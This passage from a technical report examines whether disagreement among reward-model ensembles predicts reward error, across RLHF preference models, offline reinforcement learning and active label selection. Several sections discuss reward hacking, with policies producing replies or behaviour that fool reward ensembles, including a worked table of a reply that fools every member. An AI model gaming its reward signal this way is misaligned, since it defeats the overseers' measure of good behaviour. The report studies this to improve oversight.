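Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, turned the search into a game between two language models. The first writes a reply that makes it hard to create disagreement within the ensemble. The second is given that reply and writes an alternative that maximises the variance of the ensemble's preference probabilities. An oracle model supplied the true preferences. Compared with untrained policies, the trained pair produced more comparisons on which the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a fixed threshold and its average preference was the reverse of the oracle's.

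In small experiments, searching for high disagreement again found real errors. The paper describes the connection between disagreement and error as only heuristic, since members may agree on a wrong preference or disagree while their mean is right. It also measures disagreement in preference probabilities, which saturate, so the search is not directed toward the pairs on which the ensemble is most confidently wrong.

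### Members from different model families

If five seeds of one architecture share too many errors, one option is to combine different model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did this for mathematics problems. Four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to answering "Yes". The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The evaluators were language models rather than reward models trained on labels, and one was the policy itself. The other three had entirely separate pretraining, but the policy still found solutions that the ensemble overrated.

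Afrin and Shihab estimated how much independence such a group provides. They define the effective number of members as

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)c}$$

for $J$ members whose errors have a correlation of $c$. A group of four learned judges had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The true figure may be better, because they measured error against another learned judge. As they prove, random mistakes by that reference judge look exactly like an error that all the members share, while the disagreement stays the same. Anyone who measures reward error with an imperfect evaluator will therefore tend to find too much shared error.

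A second test avoided this problem by using GSM8K's answer key. Five judges chose the best of 32 solutions to each of 120 problems. Together, they chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overrated their choices less. Subtracting a disagreement penalty from their mean score gave 10.8% correct choices, against 10.0% for the mean alone, a difference well within the noise. The model that wrote the solutions was correct on only 3% of attempts, so this test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

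In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked disagreement throughout reinforcement learning, which is closer to the measurement needed here. They trained policies using three bootstrapped reward models, with GSM8K accuracy as the true reward. They compared three starting policies that earlier training had kept close to a reference model to different degrees. For these three, average disagreement during training was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and their measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31, 43 and 146.

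Disagreement and measured damage put the three settings in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Between the second and third settings, disagreement grew by 3% while the damage more than tripled. The paper describes the correlation between disagreement and the reward gap over time only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". The gap was also negative for most of training, which under the paper's definition means predicted reward had grown less than true reward, the opposite of reward hacking. The study is too inconsistent to count as evidence for or against disagreement.

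### What a better policy can hide

Much of the case for ensembles rests on the quality of the final policy. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, for example, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement among three reward models and removed the replies with the most uncertain rewards before training. The resulting policies were better than those trained on all the replies. But removing replies also changes their number and the subjects, lengths and reward levels they cover. To attribute the improvement to the use of disagreement, one would have to compare this method with removing the same number of replies at random, and with removing them by a simple property such as length.

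A disagreement penalty can also help without doing much to locate errors. If disagreement tends to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, subtracting it acts as a second KL penalty and slows the policy down everywhere. Coste and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. With noisy labels, the plain mean did best with a KL weight of 0.1, while the variance penalty did best with 0.01 and reached a higher gold reward. If the variance penalty only slowed the policy down, the plain mean with a larger KL weight would presumably have done as well.

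Low disagreement at the end of training isn't reassuring either, because the policy has been trained to produce it. Suppose a policy can choose between three replies.

| Reply | True reward | Ensemble mean | Disagreement | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer that fools some members | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer that fools all members | 0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

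A policy that maximises the mean picks the second reply. The penalty lowers that reply's score below the good answer's, as intended, but the policy then picks the third. Disagreement falls from 2 to 0.2, while the error falls only from 4 to 3.5. The small rise in variance that Coste and colleagues saw under their penalty could therefore reflect either fewer errors or errors that the variance misses. The gold reward also rose in their case, which points to fewer errors. With human labels and no gold model, the variance alone couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

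A direct test would be to save replies from several stages of training, obtain their true rewards from a source that shares neither pretraining nor labels with the ensemble, and compute the rank correlation between disagreement and error separately at each stage. Pooling the stages would make disagreement look like a better predictor of error than it is, because disagreement and error both tend to grow during training, as they did over the length of Singh's forecasts.

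## Control tasks in which few episodes carry rewards

Simulated control tasks are well suited to comparing the ensemble's disagreement with its reward error, because the simulator computes the true reward at every step. Studies in this area more often use the simulator to run the final policy and report its return.

These policies are trained with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged episodes without trying out new behaviour. Training therefore provides no way to detect wrong reward predictions.

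### Penalising an ensemble's predicted rewards

Hu, Yang and colleagues designed their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), for this setting. In *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they train ten networks to predict the reward of each step, using squared error and a penalty on large weights. They mention neither bootstrapping nor prior functions, so the networks presumably differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. For an unlabelled step, PDS takes the lowest of the ten predictions, subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces any negative result with zero:

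$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\min_{j} r_j(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\Big\},\qquad k=25\cdot\frac{\max(\mu-\hat\mu,\,0)}{|\mu|+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the labelled data, $\hat\mu$ is the average predicted reward in the unlabelled data, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If the unlabelled data look at least as good as the labelled data, $k$ is zero and the only penalty comes from taking the minimum. This penalty is moderate, since the lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the labelled steps average 3 and the unlabelled ones appear to average 1, $k$ is about 17 and the total penalty is about 18 standard deviations. Any step whose disagreement exceeds about 5.5% of its predicted reward then gets a reward of zero. This makes PDS close to an earlier method, UDS, which gives every unlabelled step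 a reward of zero and needs no predictor.

The strength of the penalty thus depends mostly on a comparison between two averages. Disagreement determines how PDS distributes the penalty among the steps.

The guarantee in the method's name covers a version without an ensemble. It assumes that the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are both linear in $d$ known features. With high probability, the return lost compared with the best policy is then at most

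$$\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, $r_{\max}$ is the maximum reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. The coefficients $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each dataset covers the features that the best policy would encounter. A dataset that covers them in the same proportions as that policy has a coefficient of 1, and one that misses a feature direction entirely has a coefficient of 0.

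Unlabelled data contain no information about rewards, so adding more reduces the first term but not the second. If the labelled episodes miss a combination of features that the best policy needs, the second term is infinite. Even with perfect coverage, it is large. With ten features, a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and 50,000 labelled steps, it is 73 at the 90% confidence level, while the highest possible return is 100. With fewer than about 26,000 labelled steps, it exceeds 100, so the bound would hold for any policy. The theorem therefore supports caution about uncertain rewards, but it provides no useful guarantee with only a few dozen labels.

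### Returns with and without the penalty

Most of the single-task experiments used two simulated robots, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker. Hu and colleagues gave PDS 50 labelled episodes, containing 50,000 steps, and between 100,000 and 600,000 steps without rewards. The proportion of steps with rewards therefore ranged from one in 13 in the largest datasets to one in three in the smallest. The proportion was much lower in the robot-arm experiments, where as few as one episode in 500 was labelled.

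The hardest tests combined data of different quality, such as labelled episodes from an expert policy and unlabelled episodes of random actions. In the best-controlled comparison, the version without a penalty also used ten networks, so the gain can't come from averaging alone. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Ten networks, no penalty | PDS |
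|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Expert | Random | 18.9 | 77.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 91.4 | 105.1 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 39.4 | 61.5 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 78.4 | 93.8 |

PDS scored higher in all four pairings, by 14 to 59 points. However, in the paper's main results, PDS scored only 39.5 in the first pairing and 42.7 in the third, on datasets of the same size and type. The two PDS scores for the first pairing differ by 38 points, several times the variation between random seeds, and the paper does not explain the difference. In that pairing, a plain reward predictor scored 39.6 when training stopped after two passes through the data. If the lower PDS score is correct, stopping early worked as well as the penalty.

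The main results also include policies trained with all the true rewards, and policies trained with zeros for the unlabelled steps.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | All zeros (UDS) | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
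| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |

Training with PDS gave higher returns than training with the true rewards in all four pairings, and even plain prediction did so in three. In those three, correcting every reward error would have lowered the return. A high return is therefore poor evidence that the predicted rewards were accurate, or that the penalty was applied to the inaccurate ones.

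The results with random unlabelled data have a simple explanation, which is that lowering the rewards of those data steers the policy towards the expert episodes, whether or not the lower rewards are accurate. On the hopper, giving all the random steps a reward of zero did better than PDS. It is harder to explain why the true rewards did poorly when the unlabelled data came from an expert.

The multi-task experiments offer better evidence that the penalty responds to missing labels. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach different goals in a maze, and each task has rewards only for its own episodes. In the "directed" datasets, the researchers assigned each episode to the task whose goal was nearest to the robot's final position, so the labelled and unlabelled episodes visited different parts of the maze. In the "undirected" datasets, they assigned episodes at random. Compared with plain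 prediction, PDS raised scores from 26.2 to 40.0 and from 20.2 to 53.2 with directed data, but only from 27.2 to 29.2 and from 42.2 to 42.5 with undirected data.

A useful disagreement penalty should produce this pattern. But $k$ was probably also larger with directed data, because episodes that end near a goal contain more of that goal's rewards, which widens the gap between the two averages. Testing a penalty that had the same average size but did not depend on disagreement would separate the two explanations.

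On four door and drawer tasks with a robot arm, PDS averaged 119.1 and plain prediction 105.5. Nearly all of the difference came from opening a drawer, where the scores were 153.8 and 102.6. That task had only ten labelled episodes, all from an expert, so it is one of the tests closest to the few-label case this report covers. Plain prediction's scores on it had a standard deviation of 40 across five seeds, so the penalty may have prevented occasional failures more than it raised a typical score.

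### Good policies without an uncertainty estimate

Konyushkova and colleagues had far fewer labels and used no uncertainty estimate. Their predictors also had a harder input, 64-by-64-pixel images from two cameras and readings from the arm. Using step labels for 16 to 47 episodes, they compared two ways of training a success predictor. One used only the labelled episodes, while the other also used the unlabelled episodes and treated every step in them as a failure.

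The second predictor led to much better policies, nearly as good as those trained with true rewards. Using eight times as many step-labelled episodes made little further difference. Treating unlabelled steps as failures makes the predictor cautious, because it learns to give a low score to any step that doesn't resemble a labelled success. Unlike UDS, it can still give a successful unlabelled episode a high score. However, some unlabelled episodes do succeed, and the predictor is trained on wrong labels for them. An ensemble penalty for this kind of task should have to outperform this simpler method.

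For labels that cover a whole episode, Konyushkova and colleagues split the data in half and trained a predictor on each half. They then used each predictor to relabel the steps in the other half, and repeated the process several times. This made policies less sensitive to training settings. The two predictors also resembled a two-member ensemble trained on separate data, although the researchers didn't use the difference between them as an uncertainty estimate.

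The experiments needed more labels than those used for training. The researchers labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between predictors with different settings. The task with 16 step-labelled training episodes had 101 validation episodes. A held-out set of that size would also be enough for a rough check of disagreement, since a rank correlation estimated from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.1.

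Konyushkova and colleagues compared the quality of their predictors with the return of the resulting policies. Predictors that classified steps better tended to produce better policies, and those with very high classification scores reliably did. But some predictors with low scores also led to good policies, so return is an imprecise test of reward accuracy.

The harm done by reward errors also depends on the learning algorithm. Most of their experiments used CRR, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated value. When they replaced it with D4PG, which doesn't stay close to the logged actions, the policies trained on predicted rewards failed completely, although D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks with true rewards. The algorithm in the PDS experiments, IQL, also learns by weighted imitation, so an algorithm more sensitive to reward errors might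 have shown a larger benefit from the penalty, or exposed errors that the penalty missed.

### Dynamics errors: predicting the next state

Some offline methods, like the system Singh tested, train a policy in a simulator learned by an ensemble and subtract the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares several such penalties with the true error in the predicted next state, so its results apply only indirectly to reward errors.

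They ran two tests on the hopper and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In one, they trained ensembles on data from one policy and tested them on data from others. In the other, they trained policies inside the learned simulator without any penalty and picked those whose return the simulator overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' actions in the real simulator to measure the errors. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the error.

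| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation, including predicted noise | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest noise that any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

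The top row measures disagreement most directly. The second, which Lu and colleagues recommend, adds the noise that the members predict and does slightly better. Predicted noise does almost as well by itself, even though these simulators are deterministic and so have no real noise. The networks had evidently learned to output a large variance where their own predictions were poor. The last row shows that a bad summary of its predictions can make even a good ensemble look uninformative.

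On HalfCheetah, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58 for policies that exploited the model, but on Hopper it barely fell. A similar drop could occur with reward predictors, since policies can exploit them too.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the measures identified the steps with the largest errors and the steps farthest from the training data. For the most extreme 10% of steps, the standard deviation had a 90% chance of ranking a large error above an ordinary one, but only a 79% chance of ranking a distant step above a near one. The standard deviation could be low far from the data, sometimes because the predictions there were correct. For the largest 1% of errors, the chance rose to 93%, but the average precision was only 0.25. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are extreme, so most flagged steps would not be among the largest errors.

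Adding ensemble members did not reliably improve the correlation, and the best number of members varied with the robot, the data and the measure. A good rank correlation also didn't guarantee a good policy. The ensemble's variance and standard deviation ranked steps in nearly the same order, but penalties based on the variance never worked well on the hopper and improved results considerably on HalfCheetah. The scale of the penalty and the shape of its distribution evidently matter too.

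These correlations are limited evidence about reward predictors because the ensembles had more training data. The next state is always recorded, so every logged step provided a label. Each step also supplied many numbers to learn from, as in Singh's robot study. A reward predictor trained on 16 labelled episodes has neither advantage.

Behaviour can be easy to predict and still be assigned the wrong reward, so a penalty for uncertain dynamics can't replace an estimate of reward uncertainty. For example, a gripper hovering in front of a block moves just as predictably as one that holds it. *MOBODY* (2025) learns a reward function and subtracts from its predictions the disagreement among seven models of the next state. This penalty can increase when movement is unfamiliar, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward.

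*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, with an ensemble that predicts both rewards and transitions in multiplayer games. The method treats the largest difference between the members' reward predictions as a sign of missing information. This relies on the assumption, stated in the paper, that members tend to disagree on transitions about which the data contain little information.

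An experiment in *MOPO* (2020) suggests a way to test such an assumption. It compared penalties based on ensemble disagreement, predicted noise and the true error of the dynamics model. Penalties based on disagreement and on predicted noise both led to much better policies than no penalty. Predicted noise did about as well as disagreement on standard tasks and better on tasks that required unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty based on true error is a useful reference because it doesn't depend on the quality of an uncertainty estimate.

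The same experiment would be easy to run with rewards, by subtracting the true absolute error from each prediction. This restores the true reward where the prediction was too high and lowers the prediction further where it was too low. If that penalty doesn't improve the policy, we can't learn much from the final return about how well disagreement estimates error in that task.

### Value errors: predicting future return

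Other offline methods use ensembles to predict value, the total discounted reward that will follow an action. Errors in these predictions combine mistakes about rewards with mistakes about what happens later. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) examined how independent the members of such an ensemble need to be.

A value network trains on targets that combine the logged reward with an estimate of the next step's value. In many methods, all ensemble members share one cautious target, such as the mean of their estimates minus the standard deviation. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks, the total penalty for disagreement can become a bonus. This is because the shared target penalises disagreement at each step, and training sums these penalties using weights that depend on how the network generalises and can be negative.

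If each ensemble member uses its own estimates as targets, its deviations accumulate separately, and the method computes the spread across members only at the end. This spread is never negative, so the penalty cannot become a bonus. A simulation with linear value functions used 1,000 random seeds and excluded runs in which the values might diverge. With shared targets, 221 of the remaining runs produced a bonus somewhere.

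Reward predictors don't train on one another's predictions, so their disagreement doesn't have this flaw. The problem could still return after PDS penalises the rewards. In the same infinite-width analysis, a value estimate is a weighted sum of the training rewards. If some weights are negative, lowering a reward raises the value of some other action.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also compared policies. Their method, which uses fully separate networks, beat well-tuned alternatives by a wide margin on difficult maze tasks, and ensembles that use less computation did not match it. This is evidence for separate networks, but it concerns value estimates judged by return. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) argue that methods that use the lowest value in an ensemble need many members and often fail to distinguish a lack of data from randomness in the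 outcomes.

### From steps to episodes

If the members of a reward ensemble score individual steps, the correct way to estimate the uncertainty of a whole episode's return is to add up each member's step rewards and then take the standard deviation of the totals, rather than adding up the standard deviations of the steps.

Suppose one ensemble member predicts rewards of 3 and 5 for two steps, and another predicts 5 and 3. Their disagreement, measured as the sample standard deviation, is 1.41 on each step. Both predict a return of 8, so their disagreement about the return is zero. Adding the step disagreements would give 2.83.

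In general, let each step have a disagreement of $s$, and let $q$ be the correlation between the members' deviations from their mean at any two steps. The disagreement about the return of an episode with $T$ steps is

$$s_{\text{episode}}=s\sqrt{T+T(T-1)\,q}$$

If the deviations are independent across steps, $q$ is 0 and the disagreement grows with the square root of the length. If each member's predictions are too high or too low by the same amount at every step, $q$ is 1 and the disagreement grows in proportion to the length. The table uses a step disagreement of 0.1.

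| Correlation between steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than doubles the disagreement over 400 steps. Real correlations are probably much higher because neighbouring steps look alike, so an ensemble member that overrates one view of a hovering gripper will usually overrate the next.

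Reward errors and ensemble disagreements both add up over an episode, but they can be correlated differently across steps. Suppose the ensemble's mean prediction is 0.1 too high at every step of a 400-step episode, and its members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, with disagreements independent across steps. The error and the standard deviation are equal at each step, but over the whole episode the error is 40 and the standard deviation is only 2. An ensemble can therefore look well calibrated on single steps and be overconfident about returns by a factor of 20.

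PDS penalises each step separately, and the offline algorithm adds up the penalised rewards. Ignoring discounting, the minimum and the cut-off at zero, a penalty of one standard deviation per step would lower the return of a 400-step episode by 40, whether the members disagree about that return by 2 or by 40. That is enough to cover the shared error in the last example, but it also penalises long episodes heavily when the deviations would have cancelled out.

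If the labels are returns, $q$ can be negative. Members that fit a labelled return exactly predict the same total, so their deviations cancel over that episode even if they disagree about individual steps. If the disagreement is equal at every step and the correlation is equal between every pair of steps, then $q=-1/(T-1)$ and the formula gives zero. The deviations may not cancel on an unlabelled episode with a different mix of behaviour. An offline algorithm that needs a reward for every step could still receive very uncertain rewards from an episode whose return is known.

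As in Singh's forecasts, length alone can make disagreement correlate with error. In the robot-arm data, episodes ended either 20 steps after success or after 400 steps, so failures were generally longer. Any rank correlation between disagreement and error over whole episodes should be compared with the rank correlation between length and error.

### The measurement that return leaves out

These experiments leave open how ensemble disagreement relates to reward error as labels become scarce. Hu and colleagues trained a reward ensemble but reported policy returns rather than reward error, and their single-task tests always used 50 labelled episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues measured reward accuracy with different numbers of labels, but did not use an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. Lu and colleagues measured how disagreement correlated with error, but in predicting dynamics rather than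 rewards.

Zhang and colleagues extended the PDS approach in 2026 and measured return over a wide range of label counts, with 50 trials for each strategy. When they chose labels at random, they needed to label 7.06% of states in HalfCheetah (about 14,000 steps) and 2.25% in a medium-sized maze (about 45,000) to reach 95% of the return achieved with all rewards. With their own selection rule, about 1,400 and 4,000 labels were enough. They estimated uncertainty with the linear formula, so these results don't test an ensemble.

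The missing comparison between disagreement and error would need no new human labels, because the hopper and walker datasets already contain the rewards that PDS hides. One could train its ten networks on 5, 10, 20 and 50 labelled episodes, with several random draws at each size, and compute the rank correlation between disagreement and error on the remaining steps and returns. Expert and random data would need separate correlations, since pooling them could inflate the result.

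The robot-arm tasks would be a harder test because their reward predictors take images as input, and a pretrained visual backbone may lack features that the reward depends on. The hopper and walker tasks are unlikely to expose this problem because their predictors take direct measurements of the robot's body.

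## Choosing labels by disagreement as an indirect test

Few studies compare an ensemble's disagreement directly with its reward error, but many use disagreement to decide what to label next, which provides an indirect test. If ensemble members disagree most on the episodes from which the predictor has most to learn, labelling those episodes should reduce its error faster than labelling the same number at random.

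### Why the evidence is indirect

Choosing by disagreement can lose to random choice even when disagreement measures uncertainty perfectly. In a linear model with a known posterior, labelling episode $x$ lowers the variance of the prediction for episode $x'$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,x')^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Suppose an archive contains 99 ordinary grasps whose returns all depend on the same unknown coefficient, each with a variance of 0.5, and one freak episode with a variance of 1 that has nothing in common with the rest. The noise variance is 0.25. Labelling the freak episode removes 0.8 of variance in total. Labelling any ordinary grasp removes a third of a unit from each of the 99, or 33 in total. The ensemble is right to be most uncertain about the freak episode, but a random choice picks an ordinary grasp 99 times out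 of 100 and teaches the predictor far more.

Batches cause a second problem. Retraining a large model after every label takes too long, so researchers usually request many labels at once. Suppose the four most uncertain episodes are near-copies of one another, each with a variance of 1. The first label reduces their combined variance from 4 to 0.8. The next three labels remove only another 0.56, whereas labeling three unrelated episodes with a variance of 0.9 each would have removed 2.1. Retraining after the first label would have lowered the ensemble's variance on the other copies, so the unrelated episodes would have ranked next.

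Success is also hard to interpret. Selecting labels by disagreement may help because it happens to pick more varied or more difficult examples, which a simpler rule could have found without an ensemble. The test can also detect only errors that labels can correct. If a frozen backbone gives a gripping robot and a hovering one the same features, no choice of labels will separate them, so the comparison with random selection cannot show whether disagreement would have revealed the problem.

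### Atari games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward predictors, each to its own bootstrap resample of the comparisons. To choose which pairs of clips to have people compare, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three predicted preferences varied most.

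To test this rule, they replaced it with random selection and kept the ensemble. A synthetic judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The researchers concluded that selecting by disagreement impaired performance in some tasks. They call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information each would provide.

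The timing of the labels had a clearer effect than how they were selected. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the predictor learned only part of the reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, resulting in endless rallies. No selection rule could have corrected this from the early clips alone, because the policy had not yet produced the behaviour that needed labels.

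A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), went back to choosing clips uniformly at random. It reports that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had brought no improvement and had slowed updates to the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the variance rule nevertheless stayed popular, and adds that a good rule may also need to consider how diverse the queries are, how easy they are to answer and how good the behaviour they show is.

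The most favourable result on control tasks comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark whose simulated teachers err in different ways. One teacher chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows good behaviour, or declare close pairs equal.

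Lee and colleagues compared rules for selecting queries on a simulated four-legged robot, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons and ten runs per setting. Choosing queries by the disagreement among three reward models beat uniform sampling, and so did choosing them by the entropy of a single model, which is highest when the predicted preference is closest to 0.5. Choosing queries to cover as many different states as possible did not improve on uniform sampling.

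When the teacher declared close pairs equal, the uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules but still produced better policies. Lee and colleagues expect this is because uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information. But one of the uncertainty rules uses only a single model's entropy, so the result supports asking about uncertain pairs in general more than it supports choosing them by ensemble disagreement.

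*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers, also gained only modestly over uniform sampling when it selected the most uncertain clips, measured by entropy, from ten times as many candidates. How much behaviour each query covered mattered significantly more than which clips it showed.

### Redundant comparisons of summaries

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the summary comparisons on which Gleave and Irving had found no benefit. They froze a seven-billion-parameter language model and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features. They started with 320 labelled comparisons, then added 320 at a time from a pool of about 92,000 others and retrained the ensemble after each batch.

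Their basic measure of disagreement, $U$, is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If three members give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, $U$ is 0.014.

Choosing the 320 comparisons with the highest $U$ did no better than random selection on Reddit posts. The pool contains only about 14,000 distinct posts, so many comparisons involve the same post with different summaries. When $U$ is high for one pair of summaries of a post, it is often high for the others too. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were distinct, and some batches contained more than ten comparisons for one post.

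To prevent this, Melo and colleagues added a term that favours posts unlike those already labelled. Their rule selects the comparison with the highest value of

$$U(x,y,y')+\beta\Big[\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from post $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour among all the posts, measured in the language model's features, so it is large for unusual posts. $n(x)$ is the number of labelled comparisons within that neighbourhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which rises by 1 for the first comparison, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. With the settings the researchers chose ($\beta=0.01$ and $d=1$), the first labelled neighbour lowers a comparison's score by 0.01, which would cancel most of the 0.014 in the example above.

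The rule updates the counts after every choice but leaves $U$ unchanged until the batch is complete. Updating the counts takes little compute because it requires no retraining, and it kept nearly all the posts within a batch distinct for most of the experiment.

The combined rule matched the prediction quality of random selection with about 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which the ensemble had not trained on. Choosing by disagreement alone also beat random selection on the news articles, but by less.

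In the test most relevant to this report, Melo and colleagues removed each term in turn. Without $U$, the rule still spread its choices over different posts but did worse than the full rule, so disagreement added something that coverage didn't provide. Replacing $U$ with total uncertainty also made the results much worse, as expected when people judging such comparisons agree only about 60% to 75% of the time.

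The savings don't count another 33,083 labelled comparisons that the researchers used to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as $\beta$. That is more than the ensemble ever trained on, and someone with a small labelling budget couldn't collect that many.

### Asking about replies that could be best

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used the predictor to choose pairs from new replies instead of from a fixed set. They worked in batches of 32 prompts. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 replies, and a selection rule picked two for a simulated judge to compare. The judge was a reward model built on a much larger language model and fitted to human comparisons.

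The reward predictor was a small network on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features. It also took a random input, and each value of that input gave a different reward function, much like a member of an ensemble. A penalty kept the weights near their random starting values, which preserved some variety among these functions, as prior functions do.

Two of the rules used this uncertainty. The first, called infomax, chose the pair of replies whose preference probability varied most, so it tested disagreement directly. The second, double Thompson sampling, drew two reward functions at random and compared each one's top-rated reply.

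| Reply | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Infomax selects C and D for labeling because the functions disagree most about which of the two is better. But all three functions rank C and D below A and B, so the label won't affect the system's final reply. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, the only two replies that any function ranks first.

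The researchers used the learned reward to choose the best of 100 replies, then measured how often the judge preferred that reply to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than choosing pairs at random, and with fewer than the best rule they found that used no uncertainty estimate. It also did better than infomax with the same kind of predictor. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) puts the savings in this line of research at two- to fivefold.

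These results are good evidence that the uncertainty was useful, but weaker evidence that disagreement tracks error over all replies, because the winning rule concentrated on replies with high predicted rewards and the test evaluated only the top-rated reply. This focus may be an advantage in offline reinforcement learning, since labels help most for behaviour that a good policy would choose.

Asghari and colleagues report a larger saving with a later system, which needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional method that used 200,000. But the system also updated its reward model and policy continually, while the conventional method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. A change to the training rule also kept the policy from collapsing. Only part of the tenfold saving can therefore come from modelling uncertainty.

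### Checking steps in mathematical solutions

In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to choose labels for process reward models, which judge whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. They put several heads on one language model and trained the whole model, with a penalty that kept each head near its own starting weights. A larger language model, QwQ-32B, supplied the labels.

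They requested a label if the ensemble was uncertain about any step up to the first one it predicted was wrong. A step counted as uncertain if the heads' average probability that it was correct lay between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation between heads exceeded 0.005. The disagreement condition therefore only mattered for steps where the average prediction was already at least 95% confident.

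From a pool of 100,000 solutions, the rule needed half of the labels to match a model trained on all of them, scoring 0.673 on a test of finding the first error. Random selection scored 3.3 percentage points lower with the same number of labels. With 62.5% of the labels, the rule reached 0.680. Using both conditions gave better results than using either alone, so adding disagreement to a simple confidence threshold helped. With the disagreement condition alone, results improved as the number of heads grew, up to about 32.

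The disagreement condition may partly act as a stricter confidence threshold, because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. The researchers also picked the two thresholds from 12 combinations after seeing the test scores, although most of the other combinations beat random selection too.

The random baseline came from intermediate stages of the run on the full dataset. After using half of the labels, the full-dataset run was halfway through its training, while the run with selected labels was about 80% of the way through. If the learning rate fell during training, this difference would have favoured the selected labels.

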